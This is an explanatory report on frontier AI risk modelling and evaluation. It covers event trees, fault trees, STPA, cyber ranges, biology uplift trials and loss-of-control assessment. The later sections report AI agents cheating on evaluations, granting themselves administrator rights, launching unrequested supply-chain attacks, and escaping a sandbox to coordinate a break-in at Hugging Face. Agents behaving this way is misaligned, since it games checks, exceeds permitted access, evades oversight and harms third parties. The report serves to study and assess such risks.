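Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They treat a test score as one input to a risk model, because it leaves out who might misuse the capability and how well the target could defend itself. Two models with the same score on a virology test pose different risks if anyone can use one but only vetted researchers can use the other.

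They recommend that a scenario name the original threat, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the barriers that could succeed or fail, and the final harm. For deliberate misuse, the developer also has to describe the *threat actor*, the person or group intending the harm, and identify the step that the model changes.

Suppose a criminal group that can break into small firms but not large ones wants to extort money from a company that runs freight terminals at several ports. The group has to get into the company's network, extend its access to the important systems without being noticed, and shut them down. It usually fails at the second step because none of its members has the skill. A model that supplies that skill changes this step. The barriers are the developer's monitoring for misuse, the company's security team and the company's backups. If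 they all fail, the terminals close for a week and the damage could pass $1 billion.

Jackson and colleagues list four ways a model can affect an attack: making a step more likely to succeed, allowing more attacks in the same time, bringing in less skilled attackers, and helping to coordinate the stages. The freight scenario describes the first. If the model instead let the group attack fifty companies at once, the developer would need another scenario, because good backups at one company would not protect the other forty-nine.

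The choice of threat actor also affects how rigorously the developer must test. The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. A company whose scenarios included only lone amateurs could justify much weaker tests than one that also considered organised criminals.

### Event trees and fault trees

A written scenario like this one is easy for outside experts to read and criticise, but it follows only one path to harm. Engineers in other industries use more systematic methods to find the other paths.

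An *event tree* starts with one event and works forward, dividing wherever a barrier could succeed or fail. In the freight example, it could start with the group getting access to the model. Does the developer notice and close the account? If not, does the freight company detect the intrusion? If not, can it restore its systems quickly from backups? The three questions give four outcomes, from an abandoned attempt to a week-long closure. The tree shows how much depends on each barrier, and which one matters most if the others are weak.

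An event tree covers only what follows from its starting event, so it misses attacks that begin another way. It also tends to leave out how attackers adapt. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe a single moment, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other. For example, a group that loses one account can open another and try again with what it learned.

A *fault tree* works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Analysts put the harm at the top and join the causes below it with "and" or "or". The terminals close for a week only if the attackers control the main systems *and* the backups fail. The attackers could gain control with the model's help, *or* by hiring a specialist, *or* by bribing an employee. Analysts then look for the smallest combinations of causes that would be enough to produce the harm.

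A fault tree can change a developer's view of its own model. Even a model that did very well on a hacking test would add little to the risk if hacking specialists were cheap and easy to hire, but it might remove the main obstacle if they were rare. The weakness of a fault tree is that it starts from a specific disaster, so a harm that nobody has thought of never gets analysed this way.

The two methods work well together because an event tree sets out the course of an accident and fault trees explain why each barrier might fail. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant, was the first large project to use both. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends similar methods for AI and notes that aviation also combines event trees with fault trees.

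AI is harder to assess than a reactor, however, because engineers designed the reactor's parts and can list most of the ways they break, while a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never planned. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against both kinds of tree in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which examines how a developer could lose control of AI that it uses internally. They argued that the trees trace harm to a broken part and assume a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may have neither. For example, reviewers could slowly get used to approving an AI's code with less scrutiny, without any part breaking or any single event causing the change.

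### System-theoretic process analysis

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a safety engineering method, avoids this assumption and treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and software, and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally work out why those actions might happen.

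Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains that analysts consider four ways in which any action could be unsafe. Take the developer's power to suspend an account in the freight example:

- The developer might not suspend the criminals' account at all.
- It might suspend the wrong account, such as one belonging to security staff who are using the model to stop the attack.
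- It might suspend the right account too late.
- It might end the suspension too soon, after a false appeal.

STPA can find the third possibility, which the trees can easily miss. The automatic monitor might flag the account on Friday evening, and the employee on duty might follow the written procedure, which requires waiting until Monday for a manager's approval. The attack would be over by Sunday, even though everyone and everything worked as intended. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say that an AI could also behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

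STPA gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of problems without showing which deserve attention first. It also depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents could plausibly find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple control arrangement. They left systems with several AI agents, or with AI that modifies its own training, for later work. They also say their framework isn't meant to decide whether a developer should train or release a more capable model.

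Another objection is the cost. Mylius responds by citing a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging about the cost, but the judgement about preventing incidents was made with hindsight, and the service was a far more familiar kind of system than a frontier model.

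It makes sense for a developer to use trees to map what attackers might do and STPA to examine its own safeguards and staff. The Code doesn't require any of these methods by name, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't yet agree on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling. A regulator would find it hard to fault a company for choosing one method over another, but could more easily object if the company had no method. Mylius found in 2025 that the leading developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

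### How this step goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose convenient scenarios. A developer can write about attackers who are too unskilled to succeed, or end every scenario with a barrier it controls stopping the harm. This can happen unintentionally, because people who want to release a model naturally find reassuring scenarios more plausible.

The Code also gives developers a reason to write fewer scenarios. A new model can avoid outside evaluation if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It can qualify if the developer foresees no materially different scenario and the model meets other conditions on its test scores and known differences. A developer that doesn't look hard for new scenarios is more likely to meet the first condition.

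Companies that choose convenient scenarios tend not to explain the choice in their documents. A better document would explain it and also list the scenarios the company rejected, with reasons. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that sorts possible attacks by actor, target and means of attack before picking representative examples. Sorting them this way at least makes gaps visible. For example, a reader would notice at once if every attacker in a company's cyber scenarios were a novice.

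No table can show that the list of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues found no objective test of when a developer has enough scenarios, and they warn that an estimate from a partial set may be only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but it is poor support for a claim that the total risk is acceptable. It is therefore a mistake to add up the risk from five scenarios and report the sum as the total risk. The workshop's participants also doubted that complicated models were worth building on such sparse data, since they can look more accurate than they are.

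A second failure is to consider only known threats. Past incidents are useful, but they include no AI disaster of the size these laws describe. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues say nothing equivalent exists for biological and other such weapons, manipulation or loss of control. One sign of this failure is a list of harms that exactly matches the law's list, with no account of a wider search. Another is a list that stays the same for several years while the company's models gain new abilities.

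Developers can look beyond known threats by starting from the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends building scenarios from the research literature and from open-ended *red-teaming*, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of questions. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Jackson and colleagues summarise, go through a model's abilities, knowledge and access one by one and consider how each could cause harm. They include harm from the model's incompetence as well as its skill. A developer that considers only skilled hacking could overlook the risk that a model damages a power grid by misunderstanding an instruction.

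The third failure is to choose the tests before the scenarios. Companies have ready-made tests for some abilities and none for others, so they may be tempted to assess whatever is easy to measure. Touzet and colleagues find this pattern in published attempts to measure AI risk. In the freight example, a developer might measure the wrong step because it has an excellent test of whether its model can find flaws in software but none of whether the model can help an intruder extend his access.

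Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work Touzet and colleagues describe, used the better order. They first chose representative attacks, then looked for the steps that hold attackers back, and finally measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps require.

A reader can check whether the company wrote its scenarios before choosing its tests by matching each test to a step in a scenario. Tests that match no step suggest that the company wrote its scenarios afterwards, or not at all. Important steps without a test are less damning, because some can't be tested safely, but the company should acknowledge the gap in the document and explain what other evidence it used. Dates also help, since scenarios written in April can't have guided tests finished in March.

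## Testing what a model can do

A *model evaluation* tests whether a model can do what a step in a risk scenario requires. In the freight example, the developer needs to know whether its model can extend an intruder's access inside a company's network. The developer chooses a test that resembles this step, draws out the model's full abilities, runs the test, scores the attempts and works out what the score means for the scenario.

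### Choosing a test

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, such as the expert-written Virology Capabilities Test. A developer can rerun them on every new version of a model. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a user could act on its answers.

In *task-based tests*, a model tries to do something that a computer can check, such as breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 96 of these tasks for cybersecurity, ranging from ones that need only a technical background to ones that need ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about $15 for each task it could reliably solve. Each task tests one skill, so a model could pass many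 of them and still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that tests the whole attack, with the model finding its own way through. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A range suits the freight scenario because the gang's problem was moving from one part of a network to another. A long run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, but designing and building the range costs much more.

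*Expert red-teaming* lets specialists follow promising leads, so they can find dangers that nobody wrote a test for. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one such assessment by OpenAI, in which the company's GPT-6 Astra model produced a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours. One success like this proves that the model has the ability, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed, and a different expert might have missed it. The main resource red-teaming requires is the time of people with rare skills.

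A *human uplift trial* directly measures uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do, by giving the model to a random half of the volunteers. This is the slowest and most expensive method, and researchers have to substitute harmless tasks for the most dangerous ones.

### The Code's standards for a test

SB 53 leaves all these choices to the developer. In Europe, Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the AI Office's glossary divides into three qualities:

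- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test as the developer ran it. Evidence for this includes a large enough number of runs, keeping the test questions out of the training data, and reading through what the model did in each attempt.
- *External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real world.
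- *Reproducibility* means that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a developer could run a multiple-choice quiz a thousand times and get a precise, repeatable score, but that score would be almost no evidence of whether a novice could grow a virus with the model's help.

Appendix 3 also requires the testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger, which a member could show with a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The team needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineers to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score.

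The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a fixed minimum, but a company that gave its testers one week would have to explain why that was enough. Twenty business days is too short for a human trial. The largest published human trial in biology took eight weeks in the laboratory, so a developer that waits for the finished model before starting a similar trial would have to delay the release.

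The testers must also have suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers who used only the public version might mistake a refusal for an inability, and an attacker who got around the refusal would then have abilities that nobody had measured.

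The developer must also test its safeguards by trying to defeat them, for example with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

These standards were well above normal practice when the Code appeared. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism, and even those tests appeared to lack validity. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from fields such as psychology and biology and arranges them by stage, from design to documentation.

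### Drawing out the model's abilities

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, or fine-tune it on similar problems. Under the Code, testers have to match both the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the way customers will use the model. If a company plans to sell its model as an agent that runs commands on a computer, it can't rely on tests of the model as a chatbot.

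A model's test results depend heavily on how much work it can do before it has to stop. Developers measure this work in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute normally limits each cyber task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. On the ranges it allows 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

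A reader can check whether a test stopped too early by looking at a graph of the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the end, the developer has measured only the minimum the model can do, and a criminal with a larger budget might get better results.

Test results also depend on the software around the model. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original tests on AISI's 32-step range used common hacking tools and a standard program that lets the model reason, act and read the result in a loop. This setup fairly imitates a moderately capable attacker. A state intelligence agency would probably build something better, so a developer whose scenario includes such an agency needs stronger elicitation.

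Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports on their elicitation with the Code's requirements. The practices it recorded included "pass@5" scoring, which counts a success if any of five attempts works. For an attacker who can keep trying, this is a more realistic measure than an average over single attempts.

Signs of weak elicitation include using a single prompt, allowing a single attempt at each task, and testing a version of the model that kept refusing. If a report omits these details, weak elicitation is harder to detect, and a regulator should treat a low score as weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Testers also have to guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

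### Running the test enough times

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported that a later *checkpoint* (a version saved during the model's development) had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

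A model can fail a task ten times in a row by chance, even if it sometimes succeeds. If a model has the same chance of success, *p*, in every run, and the runs don't affect each other, the chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that succeeds 26% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten failures therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the tester needs about 60 runs, all of them failures. For larger tests with no successes, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

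| Successes | True success rates compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 60 | Up to 5% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% or more |

The uncertainty ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about 26% of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment and which no model had completed before. This is better evidence that it had improved than the difference in successes.

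Counting the steps a model completes gives testers more information than counting completed attacks, because it separates a model that fails at once from one that almost finishes. But it doesn't show why the model stopped. AISI points out that the model may lack a hacking skill or be unable to keep a long plan going, and a developer would need to know which before predicting what a small improvement might do.

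A low success rate can still be dangerous if attackers can try again. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 60 runs. At $85 each, those runs would cost roughly $5,100, which is not much for a criminal group. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest, so the calculation applies best when attackers have many similar targets or can work in private, such as by looking for flaws in a copy of a program.

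More runs on the same range make the result more precise only for that range. Sixty failures on one simulated network are little evidence that a model would fail on a network with a different layout. For a similar reason, AISI treats comparisons from its few ranges as weaker evidence than those from its large set of tasks. It has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing only where AISI's estimates are not yet precise enough.

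### A harder range

The Decoder reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the 32-step range. AISI had already seen that undefended networks would soon be too easy, and it went on to build harder ones. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

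AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved this cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

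AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable as a statement about the models, since better software or a larger budget might have improved their results. But it doesn't follow that they would do at least as well against a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the ways in which the target was easier than it might have been:

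- Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Because of the mistake, the runs are poor evidence about an attacker who starts outside, though they are good evidence about one who already has a foothold. The freight gang already had a foothold, so the result would still be worrying in that scenario. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

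AISI ran these tests without internet access. In August, it had reported that agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber test in which they had internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. A developer that also tests without internet access should record this as a difference between the test and the real world, because a model that can't search for information or download tools may do worse than it would for a criminal.

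### Scoring the attempts

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, obtained three very different measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The result is a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

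In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out how the final tests worked. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
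|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways of handling cheating solves the problem. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, though it may have just found an easier way. Counting it as success assumes that finding the answer is equivalent to doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

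METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

A scoring rule that is cautious for research can understate risk in a safety assessment. Researchers avoid crediting a model with work it may not have done, whereas a safety team should worry more about missing an ability the model has. A developer that reports only the lowest figure is choosing the one that suits it best. A better report would state the scoring rule, how many attempts it affected and what the scores would have been under other rules. To report this, the developer has to read the model's attempts closely enough to notice the cheating.

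### A trial with novices

The best evidence on biological uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

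The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The models gave no measurable advantage, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real advantage, and two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, an increase a biosecurity official would certainly want to know about.

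After the trial, the researchers combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

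The trial suggests that mid-2025 models probably helped novices with biology a little, but probably didn't multiply their chances of success several times over. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Participants might also have got more help from the models they had, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

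The trial may have been too easy as well. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, while a terrorist would have to find the equipment and materials. The participants also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The two studies most likely differ because laboratory work also takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

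A developer should therefore use each kind of result to assess the step of an attack that the test resembles. The computer-based study is relevant to planning an experiment or designing a sequence, and the laboratory trial is relevant to carrying it out. A company that reported only the laboratory trial would understate how much a model helps with planning, and one that reported only question scores would probably overstate the danger from novices.

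### When a test can rule out a danger

Despite these examples, capability tests can be useful evidence, because they can rule out a danger more safely than they can establish one. If a scenario depends on a model writing a working attack program, and the model can't write even a simple one after a serious effort to help it, the scenario fails at that step. Success would show only that one obstacle is missing, and the attacker may still face several others.

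A model's failure on a test shows that it can't carry out the real step only if the test is easier than that step and the model fails because it lacks the relevant ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems and had not really shown what it could do with the industrial ones. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts the following month.

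A model's failure in one laboratory's test may also reflect how hard that laboratory tried. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts achieved one against a hardened operating system. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but anyone who relied on Irregular's result alone would have underestimated the model.

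*Contamination* occurs when a model has seen the test problems, or discussions of them, during training. It makes a model look more capable than it is, so failing a contaminated test is even stronger evidence of inability than failing a clean one. Contamination is therefore a smaller problem for ruling out danger than for measuring it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on an Italian company's blog, reports that a score on one security test fell from 100% to 39% when the test was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. A large drop on fresh problems is the usual sign of contamination, though some of this drop might be because the new problems were harder, and a company blog is not the best source. Inflated scores do harm when they lead a developer to misjudge how quickly its models are improving, or to discard a test that could still be useful.

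*Saturation*, when models get nearly everything on a test right, is more serious because the test can no longer rule anything out. On AISI's six longest cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models did so well that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A saturated test gives only a minimum estimate of a model's ability. Two models could both score 100% even if one were far more dangerous, because the test has no tasks that only the stronger one could do.

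A company's report on a saturated test can also include a reassuring sentence such as "the new model performed no better than the last one", which is true of any two models with perfect scores. Readers should therefore look for the score and for some tasks that the model failed.

In biology, Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperform experts on question sets about laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. A developer can't use a high score on such a test to argue that its model is safe, and the laboratory evidence that might support that argument comes from older models. In cybersecurity, AISI's hardest cyber range was useful for only one round of testing.

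A developer whose tests are saturated can build harder ones or run a trial with people, but both take months. It can instead assume that the model has the ability and assign the model a *risk tier*, the level at which the developer's framework demands stronger safeguards, accordingly. This is quicker and errs on the side of safety, but the case for release then depends on the safeguards and the other obstacles an attacker faces. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards at least as hard as it would have tested the model.

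## Assessing the risk of losing control of a model

Capability tests can rule out some loss-of-control risks, as they can for misuse. For example, a model that can't break out of an isolated computer won't escape from one. But once a model has the ability, the two risks need different evidence. For misuse, the developer can assume that somebody wants to do harm and estimate how much the model would help them. In a loss of control, the model's own actions cause the harm, possibly without anyone intending it. The developer therefore needs evidence of the model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

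The risk of losing control of a model also begins earlier than the risk of criminal misuse. Criminals can't use a model until the developer releases it or they steal it, but the developer's staff may run it for months before release, sometimes with its safeguards off. An assessment that starts shortly before release can therefore come too late.

### Loss of control in the law

SB 53's list of incidents includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but the act doesn't define "evading" or "control". Getting around a block on internet access would seem to qualify, while ignoring a formatting instruction presumably wouldn't. Evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if the deaths or damage also reach the legal minimum, so a developer has to work out how a model that evaded control could cause that much harm.

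In its findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature attributes catastrophic risk to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and lists loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. A framework that covered only malicious use would therefore omit some of the risks the legislature identified.

The framework must also describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The act doesn't define internal use. Testing a model inside the company fits the ordinary meaning of the term, but a company could argue that it covers only models the company uses for its own work. Training is less clearly covered, since a model partway through training may not yet have passed 10^26 operations. The developer sends California confidential summaries of these assessments, normally every three months.

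The EU's Code covers loss of control without requiring a minimum amount of damage, and it clearly applies before release. A signatory must decide whether to proceed with a model's development, use and sale based on its own judgement of whether the risk is acceptable, and it must track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". It is less clear whether the Code covers a research model that a company never intends to sell, because the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

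### Four kinds of evidence

The first is capability testing, which covers abilities such as finding flaws in software, working for a long time without supervision and coordinating with other copies of the model. Developers train for some of these abilities because customers want them, so a test is unlikely to rule those out.

A *propensity test* gives a model a task along with a forbidden way to complete it, and testers count how often the model uses the forbidden method. The difficulty of the task matters a great deal, as OpenAI found with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to build a working attack on software using a particular flaw. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that came up when OpenAI's *agents* (copies of a model working on their own with software tools)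 began helping each other to cheat. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join in. A developer that tests propensity with short, solvable tasks will probably see better behaviour than the model shows in practice.

If a model misbehaves in such a test, the developer knows that it will do so under at least some conditions. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer sees no forbidden actions in 1,000 runs. By the rule in the previous section, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. If the company then starts 30,000 agents, they would take about 90 forbidden actions at that rate. The calculation assumes that the agents don't affect each other, so it would understate the danger if hundreds of agents copied one agent's rare act.

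Developers can also audit what a model did during training and in ordinary use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*, and reviewers can search these records for signs of cheating. OpenAI searched millions of runs this way. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the software had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding.

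An audit like this can reveal how a bad habit develops, and covers behaviour that nobody staged. But reviewers mostly find what they are looking for. OpenAI ran these searches after the harm had occurred, and acknowledges that hindsight improved them.

Incident records are the most direct evidence that a model will misbehave in real conditions. A developer can't tell from them how often it does so without also knowing how many runs went well, and the records omit any incident that nobody noticed.

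### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, its good behaviour in the test may tell the developer little about what it will do in real use. Because evaluation awareness can increase during training, a reassuring result from an early version may not hold for the finished model.

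AISI ran simulated tests on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a *supply-chain attack* (an attack through software that other organisations rely on), although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A more capable model may complete more of the attacks it starts, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra attempts them more often. Either way, a developer would need a strong reason to dismiss a rate of 29.2%.

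The model's instructions and surrounding software also affect the result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. However, the incident happened in a research setting without those protections. A developer assessing internal use should therefore report the rate for the settings its own staff use.

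### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model, which it had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had placed each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

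The agents got onto the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

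OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a message board that one agent had improvised to ask for help with an impossible task. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but treated helping the other agents as more important.

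The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers within hours. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

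This matters for the assessment because a developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might only hide the answers better. On the investigators' account, the agents would still have had a reason to attack, since they already had the answers and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate. This account is the more detailed of the two and rests on the agents' own reasoning and messages, but it has serious limits. The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they accept that this model, which was involved in the attack, might have misled them.

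OpenAI also excluded some important questions from the investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data. Without that access, investigators can describe what the agents did in July but can't measure how likely the models are to do it again.

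### The earlier warnings

Some of the evidence was public before the attack, including METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) quotes an earlier METR report, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". These reports established that models were prone to cheating, but not that a model would attack another company in order to cheat.

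OpenAI had more specific evidence inside the company:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages and got onto the internet without permission. One internal team noticed both.
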